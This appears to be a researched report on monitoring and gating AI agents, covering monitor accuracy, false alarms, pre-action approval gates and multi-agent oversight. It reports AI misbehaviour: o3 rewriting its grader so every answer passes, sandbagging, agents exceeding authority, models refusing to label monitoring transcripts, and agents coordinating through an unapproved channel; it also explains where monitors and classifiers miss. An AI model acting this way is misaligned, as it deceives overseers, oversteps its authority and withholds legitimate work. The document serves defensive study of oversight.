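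METR also had a language model rewrite the reasoning to make it harder to follow. Some versions were shorter or vaguer, some mixed several languages, and some added irrelevant remarks. The monitors did about as well as before. This is mildly reassuring about untidy reasoning, but the rewritten versions still contained most of the original thoughts. The test therefore doesn't show how well monitors would do if a model left its intention out altogether.

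So far, models' reasoning and comments have often shown what they were trying to do. OpenAI's long-running model stated in both that it was trying to get around the scanner. Whether this lasts depends partly on training. If developers reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the reasoning may come to look acceptable while the model's behavior stays the same. Anthropic tries to avoid such training for that reason, but found that configuration errors had introduced it into some of its training runs. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month to rebuild the system.

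Even full access may not be enough to detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models by questioning them, examining their internals or training them further, but could not do so reliably. This task differed from METR's because the second team judged whole models rather than single transcripts. Still, the result suggests that METR's 78% partly reflects how obvious many of the prompted examples were, a limitation METR itself notes.

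### The rerun with newer models

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test a year later. They reused two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept the prompt close to METR's so the results would be comparable.

| Share caught by the best monitors at a 5% false-alarm rate | METR, October 2025 | Hall and Thompson, October 2026 |
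|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

After a year of rapid progress in AI, it seems that detecting reward hacking on this dataset is nearly solved, while detecting sandbagging has barely improved. The numbers are too noisy to support firm conclusions, but they fit what we would expect if the remaining sandbagging cases contain little evidence for even a highly capable reader to find.

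In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. It found that it shared some software with its grading program, and changed the grading function so that every answer passed. It described this in its reasoning, and every monitor caught it.

Hall and Thompson also wanted to test two more of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals. Upgrading to a newer model could therefore stop a company's monitor from working. The software around the monitor should count a refusal as an unread run, because if it treats a missing score as zero, every refused run will look harmless.

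MALT is also limited as a guide to ordinary use because its agents were working on test problems. Hall and Thompson therefore added a second dataset of risky things that agents did while working for real users, which is closer to what a company's monitor would read. A purchasing agent, for example, has no test score to cheat on and is more likely to exceed its authority while trying to finish an order. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors detect a variety of bad behaviour fairly well, but produce more and more false alarms as one tries to catch every case. They consider the models they tested unsuitable where an organisation must catch nearly everything, but extremely useful where it only wants to know how common misbehaviour is.

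### Eighty true alerts among 5,075

False alarms matter so much because bad runs are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad, and its monitor catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 80 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,075 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alerts are true, so the precision is 1.6%. The monitor still helps, since a reviewer has about 5,000 runs to check instead of 100,000. But the reviewer will dismiss more than 60 false alarms for every real one, and the monitor missed 20 bad runs.

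The same monitor looks far better on a test set where bad runs are common. Among MALT's reviewed runs, 1,676 have a labelled behaviour and 1,014 are harmless. With that mixture, the same two error rates would give a precision of 96%. To interpret a vendor's precision figure, a buyer therefore needs to know what share of the test cases were bad.

Incidents can be even rarer in real data than in the example. The review that Anthropic began in July covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress who had asked the company for information. If each incident involved one run, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would have raised about 7,050 false alarms and two or three true ones.

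In the example, catching all 100 bad runs would raise the monitor's precision only from 1.6% to 2%, but cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 44%. METR acknowledges that its monitors still need a lot of improvement for uses that can tolerate very few false alarms.

A second monitor could review the 5,075 alerts. With the same error rates, it would keep 64 of the true alerts and about 250 of the false ones, which raises precision to 20%. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same harmless runs, the second will remove few of the false alerts.

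### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson's more optimistic claim is that such monitors can measure how often agents misbehave, even if they cannot find every case. This sounds reasonable, because errors that are fatal for individual cases can often be corrected in an average. The share of runs that a monitor flags comes partly from bad runs and partly from harmless ones:

flag rate = share bad × detection rate + share harmless × false-alarm rate

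Since the harmless share is one minus the bad share, this can be rearranged:

share bad = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the flag rate is 5.075%. Subtracting 5% leaves 0.075%, and dividing that by 75% gives 0.1%, or 100 runs in 100,000. This is the correct rate, even though 98% of the alerts are false.

It does so only because the example assumes a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. The next table shows what happens when the company believes the rate is 5% but the true rate is slightly different.

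| True false-alarm rate | Alerts | Estimated share of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 4,975 | −0.03% |
| 5.0% | 5,075 | 0.10% |
| 5.1% | 5,175 | 0.23% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate either more than doubles the estimate or gives an impossible negative value. No company is likely to know the rate that precisely. MALT's 1,014 reviewed harmless runs would be enough to estimate a 5% rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points. To get within 0.1 points, people would have to check around 180,000 harmless runs by hand, which is more runs than the company has. The rate also depends on the kind of work, so a figure measured on coding tasks would not apply to purchasing.

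Even if the true false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, chance alone could easily make the number of false alarms 135 higher or lower than expected, which is more than the signal of 80 the company is looking for.

The claim holds up much better for common misbehaviour. If 10% of runs were bad, the same mistake about the false-alarm rate (4.9% instead of 5%) would give an estimate of 9.9%. Hall and Thompson are therefore right about how often coding agents overstate their success, if that happens in a sizeable share of runs, but wrong about rare events such as unauthorised access to other people's computers, at least with a false-alarm rate near 5%.

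For rare events, combining the monitor with some manual review works better. The company could have people review 500 of the 5,075 alerts, picked at random. They would find about eight true ones. Scaling up gives about 81 true alerts in total, and dividing by the 80% detection rate gives roughly 100 bad runs. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight cases, but it no longer depends on the false-alarm rate. Without the monitor, a review of 500 runs picked at random would most likely find no bad runs.

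This method still depends on the detection rate. If the monitor catches 80% of METR's examples but only 40% of the company's own bad runs, the true number of bad runs is twice the estimate, and reviewing alerts won't reveal the error. Finding it would require searching the 94,925 runs that raised no alert, or planting known bad runs among the ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor flags.

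## Checks that stop or approve an action before it happens

A check that runs before a payment is made can stop a bad one that a monitor would only report afterwards, but it has to approve or block the payment before anyone can see the result.

### One payment through a gate

Suppose the payment agent proposes paying supplier 118 for pump seals. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate for company agents that could handle this request. Agents must submit every proposed action as a form with seven fields, not as free text.

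| Field | Value for this payment |
|---|---|
| Agent | Payment agent |
| Operation | Release payment |
| Resource | The department's bank account |
| Purpose | Settle the invoice for order 8813 |
| Context | €6,000, supplier 118, account number changed nine days ago |
| Evidence | Order, invoice, delivery note |
| Time | Friday, 15:40 |

The gate compares the form with the department's rules. Each rule has a condition and an outcome, and it may also list documents that the gate must see. The department might start with these:

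- Deny a payment if the same agent chose the supplier.
- Refer a payment to a person if the supplier's account number changed in the past 30 days.
- Allow a payment under €10,000 if there is an order, an invoice and a delivery note.

The payment agent did not choose the supplier, so the first rule does not apply. The other two rules do apply, and the stricter one takes precedence. The payment therefore goes to a person for review.

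If the account number had been an old one, only the last rule would apply, and VeriWeave would check whether each document is current, signed, from a trustworthy source and free of contradictions. It also counts documents by type, so ten emails that mention a delivery cannot replace the delivery note. If the note is missing, the payment goes to a person, as does any action that no rule covers.

Some questions are hard to write as rules, such as whether the invoice matches the order if it charges for "seals and fitting" and the order lists only seals. VeriWeave keeps language models out of the final decision, so the department would have to send such cases to staff. Other gates let a model judge them. This is fairly safe if the model can only allow the payment or refer it to staff, because the fixed rules have already established that the amount is small and the account is not new.

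### Why denial comes first

Rules written at different times will sometimes conflict. Suppose somebody adds a rule that allows all payments under €500, to speed up small purchases. The supplier research agent then tries to pay €300 to a supplier it chose itself. The new rule allows this, but the separation-of-duties rule forbids it.

VeriWeave always ranks denial above review and review above permission, so adding a permissive rule can never cancel a prohibition. If the gate instead applied the first matching rule, its decision would depend on the order of the rules in the file, and an employee who tidied up the file could accidentally allow a prohibited action. The drawback of VeriWeave's ranking is that people can correct a badly written prohibition only by changing it, not by adding exceptions elsewhere.

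If the gate's server crashes, either every payment stops (the gate "fails closed") or every payment goes through unchecked (it "fails open"). *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that failing closed is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the control, and that a check that takes too long should count as a block. This seems right for the purchasing department, since a supplier paid on Monday instead of Friday loses little. It would be a worse choice for an agent that shuts down overheating machines. The department still needs a manual route for urgent payments, or staff will be tempted to switch the gate off.

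### Two orders of €6,000

The ordering agent orders €6,000 of parts from supplier 118 on Monday and another €6,000 on Thursday. Together the orders break the department's €10,000 rule, but a gate that checks each order separately approves both.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that many of the violations organisations care about look like this. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential database and also to send email, but reading the database and then emailing an outsider could be a leak. Access permissions cannot express the difference, because the agent needs both permissions for its ordinary work. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a leak less likely but cannot prevent it. The gate has to take into account what happened earlier, so Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function with four inputs:

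π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

A is the agent, including its entry in the register. P is the path, meaning the steps the agent has completed in this run, each with its type, input and output. The proposed next step is s\*, which has no output yet. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the policy. An ordinary access permission is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of step.

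For the spending rule, let W be the amount already ordered from the supplier this week and a the amount of the new order. π is 1 if W + a is more than €10,000 and nobody has approved the excess, and 0 otherwise.

| Order | W | a | W + a | π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €0 | €6,000 | €6,000 | 0 | The order goes out |
| Thursday | €6,000 | €6,000 | €12,000 | 1 | A person has to approve it |

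If each order is a separate run, the path of Thursday's run does not include Monday's order, so the gate can get W only from the shared record. A policy that checked only one run's path would miss the breach.

If both orders arrive at the same moment, both checks may read W as zero and let both orders pass. Kaptein and colleagues describe a working system from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work. Its shared record can lag slightly behind events and miss such cases. The standard remedy for spending limits is for the gate to check the total and reserve the new amount in a single database operation, so that the next check includes the reserved amount. The gate releases that amount if the order fails.

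A gate with several policies must combine their results. Kaptein and colleagues use this formula for the probability that a step breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, the gate lets the step pass, blocks it and ends the task, or pauses to ask a person or give the agent a hint. This works well for yes-or-no policies like the spending rule, since a single 1 makes v equal to 1. It is less reliable for policies that return values in between. Ten policies that each return 5% give a v of about 40%, so the gate may stop an action even though every individual score is low. The formula is also correct only if the policies fail independently of one another, and two policies that check for the same kind of fraud don't. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of policies can block too much, and that nobody yet has enough labelled data to make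 the probabilities accurate. For now, Kyvvu's system treats its numbers as severity scores.

The paper contains no experiments, but its central claim hardly needs them, because the two orders are enough to show that single-action checks cannot enforce the rule. The paper does not show whether a company could write and maintain hundreds of such policies in practice.

### Sixty thousand synthetic cases

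Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their gate on their own benchmark, GovernBench. A program generated 60,000 cases, 2,000 from each of 30 random starting points, covering public administration, healthcare, finance, software engineering and office work. Some cases contained outdated documents, forged signatures or actions the rules did not mention. A second program, the "oracle", labelled each case by applying a reference policy.

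VeriWeave agreed with the oracle on 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that the oracle would have stopped. Its roughly 670 errors were therefore needless reviews or denials, or cases where it chose one when the other was correct. Conventional permissions based on an agent's role were right in only 58.6% of cases and wrongly allowed many actions. The comparison favors VeriWeave because role permissions cannot request a document or a reviewer, and many of the test cases need one.

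The researchers then removed one part of the gate at a time.

| Part removed | Share of all cases wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Check for required evidence | 28.7% |
| Priority of denial | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% |
| Mandatory human review | 8.9% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 6.7% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.1% |

Each part evidently has an effect, but the ranking depends on the mix of cases the program generated. If it had generated few conflicting rules, removing the priority given to denials would have made little difference.

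The bigger limitation is that the oracle follows the same logic as the gate, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge. A high score shows that the software does what its designers intended, but it cannot show that a company's rules are sensible, that the form describes the action truthfully, or that real cases fit the form.

A second, much smaller test is more informative because people supplied the answers. The researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and two reviewers judged them separately without seeing any system's decisions. The reviewers agreed on every case and would have allowed 80 actions, referred 20 and denied 50.

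| | Cases decided as the reviewers did | Actions wrongly allowed | Allowable actions sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriWeave | 120 of 150 | 0 | 30 of 80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | 146 of 150 | 0 | 1 of 80 |

Two widely used rule engines, OPA and Cedar, got the same score as VeriWeave when running equivalent rules. The engines applied the rules correctly. The errors came from the rules themselves, because the developers who wrote them had been more cautious than the reviewers on 30 cases.

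In its other three errors, the language model referred actions that the reviewers would have denied. It never wrongly allowed an action, which is encouraging, but only 70 of the scenarios involved an action that should have been stopped. Zero errors in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of about 4%, which would be far too high for payments. The reviewers' perfect agreement also suggests that the scenarios were fairly clear-cut.

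### IBM's five checkpoints

VeriWeave puts a single gate in front of each action. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy layer that intervenes at five points in CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM.

| Checkpoint | What it does |
|---|---|
| Intent guard | Ends a forbidden request before the agent starts on it |
| Playbook | Adds step-by-step instructions for a known kind of task |
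| Tool guide | Adds warnings and advice to the descriptions of tools |
| Tool approval | Pauses before a sensitive tool runs and waits for a person |
| Output formatter | Puts the final answer into a required form |

Only the intent guard and tool approval can stop an action. In IBM's demonstration, a user asks the agent to delete every contact in a customer database, and the intent guard ends the task. The guard recognises forbidden requests by keywords or by similarity of meaning, so it can miss one in unfamiliar wording. When this happens in the demonstration, the agent writes code to delete a database. Tool approval scans the code for sensitive tools, finds one and waits for a person to confirm.

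Tool approval is a better model for the purchasing department than the intent guard because it depends on what the agent is about to do, not on how somebody phrased the request. A check on the payment function runs on every payment made through it, whatever the original message said.

Shlomov and colleagues report that the policy layer raised the share of tasks completed by 15 to 38 percentage points across three models and two sets of office tasks, one of 27 and one of 26. On the harder set, GPT-4.1's completion rate rose from 28.5% to 66.2%, but the model processed more than three times as much text, which adds to the cost. In the most detailed test, the five policies consisted of instructions for the agent and warnings about unreliable tools. The gains are good evidence that clear instructions help an agent do its job, but they do not show how often the approval step would stop a harmful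 action.

### A model that answers permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, the company's alternative, a model decides in the user's place.

Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. A classifier checks all other actions in two stages, much like the layered monitors. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons about the actions it flagged.

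| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also misses more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic one because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

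In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who asks for a tidy-up of some proposed code changes has not agreed to overwrite the project's history, and an employee who tells the payment agent to "settle things with supplier 118" has not approved a new bank account.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This makes it harder for misleading text from the agent or a malicious document to get an action approved, but the classifier also cannot tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. A payment gate built this way would not see invoices the agent retrieved with its tools, so it should fetch each invoice itself from a system that the payment agent cannot edit.

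When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. A false alarm usually means the agent has to make one more attempt, which is much less disruptive than halting the task.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate for manual prompts had reached 97% by August 2026. That alone does not prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

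The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. An accountant who is responsible for the money would probably catch more than one in seven bad payments. Still, the decline over a session is a problem for any check that refers many cases to the same person.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The test used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues consider these results compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests.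 They ran the test in April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate on attacks that Apollo Research planted in coding sessions fell from 12% to 7%.

The gap between 17% and 81% suggests that a company's results will depend heavily on how precisely its staff write instructions. From version 2.1.283, new Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has set a different mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

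### Fixed rules against model judgement

Rules and models that check only the description of an action can miss harmful effects. For example, a developer may ask an agent to run a script that clears out temporary files. The same command may delete only those files in one project but also delete the source code in another.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, each with a harmless twin that used the same command. Without any gate, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The figure was 69.6% with a mostly rule-based checker and 62.7% with auto mode, although the researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier. Their own gate, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. Caper reduced the figure to 7.8% and blocked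 only 1% of the harmless twins. Without the report, the same model blocked 62% of the twins, so the information it received evidently mattered more than its strictness.

Nobody can try out a bank transfer and then undo it, so Wu and colleagues cut off the network in their isolated copy. A payment form states the amount and the account, so the gate can check most of the payment's effect in advance. This works only if every payment has to go through the form. An agent that can run arbitrary code and also holds the bank password may find another way to pay.

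Fixed rules are the better choice for anything the department can express in terms of amounts, accounts, roles and dates. They are also faster. In the 150-scenario test, OPA took about 2 milliseconds per decision and the language model took 1.3 seconds. Caper's model typically takes 3.2 seconds, a delay that hardly matters for a single payment but would add over ten minutes to a run of 200 commands.

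A model can catch problems that no rule covers, but its mistakes are harder to correct than a faulty rule, which is easy to find and fix. Anthropic tried to reduce the misjudgements about consent by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The department should therefore let a model hold payments that the rules would allow, but never let it release one that a rule has denied.

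The number of false alarms determines how useful this is. If the department makes 50,000 harmless payments a year, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means 200 needless holds. The 32% rate that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous requests would mean 16,000, or more than 60 every working day, and staff would soon approve them without looking. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new gate for a while without letting it block anything, as do Mohsenzadegan and colleagues. The department can then count how many payments the gate would have held and correct the rules before any payments are delayed.

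## Supervising workflows in which agents delegate to one another

One of the payment gate's rules denies a payment if the agent sending it also chose the supplier. The supplier research agent can comply with that rule and still get its chosen supplier paid by asking the payment agent to send the money.

### A payment that every permission allowed

Suppose supplier 118 sends a €6,000 invoice for "seals and fitting", although the order listed only seals. The research agent, which chose this supplier, reads the invoice, judges the charge fair and tells the payment agent the invoice is fine. The payment agent would normally match the invoice to the order itself, but this time it relies on the message and releases the money. The gate allows the payment because the order, invoice and delivery note all exist, the amount is under €10,000, and the payment agent did not choose the supplier.

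Both agents stayed within their permissions. The research agent may read invoices and send messages, and the payment agent may release payments. But one agent both picked the supplier and approved its bill, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. Security engineers call a program in the payment agent's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

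Errors pass from one agent to the next along with the work. The payment agent treated the research agent's opinion of the invoice as fact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case among agents that worked in sequence, where the later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied real evidence. Ordinary software often stops with an error message where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can carry on, and the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

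A monitor that reads one trace at a time would probably miss the breach.

| Trace | What it contains | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Research agent, Monday | It compares suppliers and picks 118 | This is its job |
| Research agent, Friday | It reads an invoice and sends a message | It may do both |
| Payment agent, Friday | It receives a message and three documents, then pays €6,000 | The documents are in order |

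The Friday traces show that the research agent vouched for the invoice, but only Monday's trace shows that it also chose the supplier.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the best-known study of how teams of agents fail. Their list of failures, MAST, has 14 types in three groups. It was first based on five software frameworks and 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and later on seven frameworks and more than 1,600 traces, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which takes them from a version with just over 200 traces.

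| Group | Share of failures | Examples of failure types | A possible case in purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | An agent ignores its task or its role | The research agent approves an invoice |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent withholds information or ignores what another agent provides | The research agent does not mention that a quote has expired |
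| Verification | 21% | An agent skips a check or does it wrongly | The payment agent does not match the invoice to the order |

These shares depend on the frameworks and tasks that Cemri and colleagues chose, so a company should not expect the same mix. They also draw a broader and more useful conclusion, that better models will not be enough because an organisation of capable members can still fail if its structure is bad. The €6,000 payment supports this, since a more capable payment agent with the same instructions might also have trusted the message. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, in its account of the early version, reports that clearer roles and better coordination did not solve the problem on their own either.

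MAST covers agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. If the research agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, neither company can see the other's records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures get worse in this setting, including distortion of a task's scope during delegation. Others have no equivalent in MAST, such as failing to discover that another agent has a needed capability. A purchasing department that has addressed every failure in MAST may therefore still have trouble with outside agents.

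### Authority that can only narrow

One remedy is to let authority shrink at a handoff but never grow. The agent that delegates can pass on only authority it already has, and the agent that receives the task can use that authority only where its own permissions also allow it:

usable authority = authority passed on ∩ receiver's own permissions

The symbol ∩ means the items that appear in both sets. For this purchase, the research agent has authority to read quotes and invoices and to name a supplier. The payment agent has permission to read invoices and release payments. Only reading invoices appears in both sets, so a request from the research agent cannot lead to a payment.

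But the rule would stop the whole department from working if it were applied literally. The research agent passes work to the ordering agent, which has to spend money. If authority could pass only along that chain, the research agent would need spending authority to pass on. The department can avoid this by giving each agent a separate token for the purchase, based on Jana Novak's original request. The research agent would then hand over a supplier's name and a price, and the ordering agent would already have authority to spend up to, say, €7,000.

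Delegation can also multiply limits. An ordering agent with a €7,000 limit might split its task among three helper agents and give each of them a €7,000 limit. No helper has a higher limit than the ordering agent, but together they can spend €21,000. To prevent this, the helpers' limits have to add up to no more than €7,000, or all three have to draw on one shared balance of €7,000.

The department must also know which permissions each agent needs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find unnecessary permissions by reading 1,187 agent configurations before the agents ran. Results were measured by F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1. Flagging every permission as unnecessary scored 0.60, a set of fixed rules scored 0.65, and a language model scored 0.70.

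Even the language model's modest advantage is uncertain. In one of the six sources of configurations, the necessary permission always came first in the list, so a rule based only on position got a perfect score. Zhao and colleagues found and reported this themselves. For a department with four agents, having a person review each permission seems safer.

### Checking the whole purchase

Narrowing authority would have blocked the €6,000 payment, but it does not enforce separation of duties in general. If somebody later lets the research agent pay for product samples, that agent will have payment authority to pass on. The gate therefore also needs to compare who chose the supplier, who approved the invoice and who released the money. A policy over sequences of steps can do this if its record covers the whole purchase.

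The rule has to distinguish between handing over information and approving a payment. If it denied every payment that could be traced back to the agent that chose the supplier, it would block all legitimate payments too, because that agent's choice led to the order and the order led to the invoice. The department could give each handoff a type, such as "information", "request" or "approval", and have the gate reject approvals from the research agent.

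However, agents usually write to one another in free text, and a message labelled "information" can still contain the sentence "this invoice is fine, please pay". A simpler solution is to change the procedure so that the payment agent starts work only when the accounts system registers an invoice, looks up the order itself, and never relies on another agent's claim that the invoice and order match. The gate can enforce most of this by requiring a record of the match from the accounts system before each payment.

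### Project Vend's AI chief executive

Another option is to put a supervising agent in charge. *Project Vend* (2025) describes Anthropic's test of this in a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, an AI shopkeeper named Claudius ran the business alone and lost money, partly because it gave customers discounts too readily. For the second phase, Anthropic added a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report to the CEO through a Slack channel and ask it to approve financial decisions.

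| After the CEO arrived | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The CEO approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently and refused more than a hundred. It appeared strict about discounts, but refunds and credits cost the shop more per sale than discounts because they gave up all the revenue. At times the two agents chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence".

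The shop did start to make money, and weeks with losses became rare. But Anthropic had also introduced newer models, better instructions, and tools that let Claudius see what it had paid for its stock, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. Anthropic suspects that the business improved in spite of the CEO. Anthropic found that procedures helped more, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before it quoted them. A second new agent, which designed and sold merchandise, was also more successful than the CEO, perhaps because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

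The CEO and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large quantity of onions months in advance, both agents were ready to agree. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also announced, after an unsupported claim about a vote, that a member of staff was the real CEO, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

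The main lesson for the purchasing department is what to withhold from a supervising agent. Anthropic never gave Claudius access to a payment interface, so a person had to check every purchase. The department's supervisor might reasonably chase late orders or set priorities, but the spending limit should stay in the gate. Agents should also recognise their supervisor by its credentials and ignore claims about authority made in conversation.

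### Peers and outside overseers

Agents can also review one another's work. For example, the ordering agent might check each payment, and the payment agent might check each order. Peers already have much of the relevant information, and one may notice another's mistake. *The Six Sigma Agent* takes a related approach, seeking reliability through redundancy and consensus among agents.

Agreement can also hide the right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes one case in which the single correct view disappeared when the agents criticised one another's answers, and another in which the agents settled on a value near the middle of their estimates. These individual cases cannot show how often peer review makes answers worse, but they do suggest that a department should record each reviewer's opinion before that reviewer sees the others' and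 send disagreements to a person.

In the third arrangement, an overseer outside the workflow reads all the agents' traffic. It has no orders to complete, and it can connect Monday's choice of supplier with Friday's payment. It can still miss what agents exchange through other channels. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a channel nobody had approved.

Deloitte's *Taking a first step* describes an arrangement between an outside overseer and a built-in check. Deloitte reports testing monitors, reviewers and protectors in a lending workflow called LoanOps. They checked material such as loan payoff figures, email summaries and draft replies for invented content, missing information and compliance breaches. The response depended on how serious the problem was and how much it could affect the business. Deloitte built these checks into the workflow from the first step, where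 the system identifies what a request is about, to the final compliance check.

Deloitte's public summary gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or cost, so it shows that such a system can be built but not that it works well. Deloitte also sells advice on this subject, though it warns buyers about vendor hype and says the guardian agents themselves need supervision.

| Arrangement | Would it catch the €6,000 payment? | Main weakness |
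|---|---|---|
| Supervising agent | Only if it receives the history of the purchase along with the request | Its own targets may conflict with its checks |
| Peer review | Possibly, if a reviewer knows who chose the supplier | Reviewers may adopt one another's mistakes |
| Outside overseer | Yes, if it links the traces by purchase number | It may find the breach only after the money has gone |

None of these accounts compares the arrangements on the same workflow. On the evidence so far, the outside overseer combined with a gate that stops the payment seems the best choice for the purchasing department. A supervising agent adds another agent whose decisions somebody has to check, and Project Vend gives little reason to expect it to help much.

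### Which agent caused the failure

After a failure, the department needs to know which agent to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of whether language models can identify that agent. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts identified the decisive error in each failure, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure.

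Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of presenting a log to GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but was correct only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

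The methods did better at finding patterns across failures. In the 58 failures of Magentic-One, the system with a web-browsing agent and a coding agent, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause. A department could use such a result to decide which agent to improve first, even if many individual verdicts were wrong.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), another early benchmark, set a more demanding task, in which a model had to find every error in a trace and name its type. People had marked 841 errors in 148 traces from a multi-agent research system and a single coding agent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right only 11% of the time. Many traces were too long for some of the models to process.

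Results have improved since then, although the tests differ too much to form a single trend.

| Test | What the model received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Short logs from the 2025 test | Not tested | 45–50% |

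The two middle rows come from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 220 failures from three systems. Without the instructions and messages that each agent received, or the description of the system, the model found the right step little more than half as often. When it could also rerun the system to test its hypotheses, its accuracy on steps rose only to 33.3%. Failures are much harder for a company to investigate if it saves only its agents' outputs and not their inputs.

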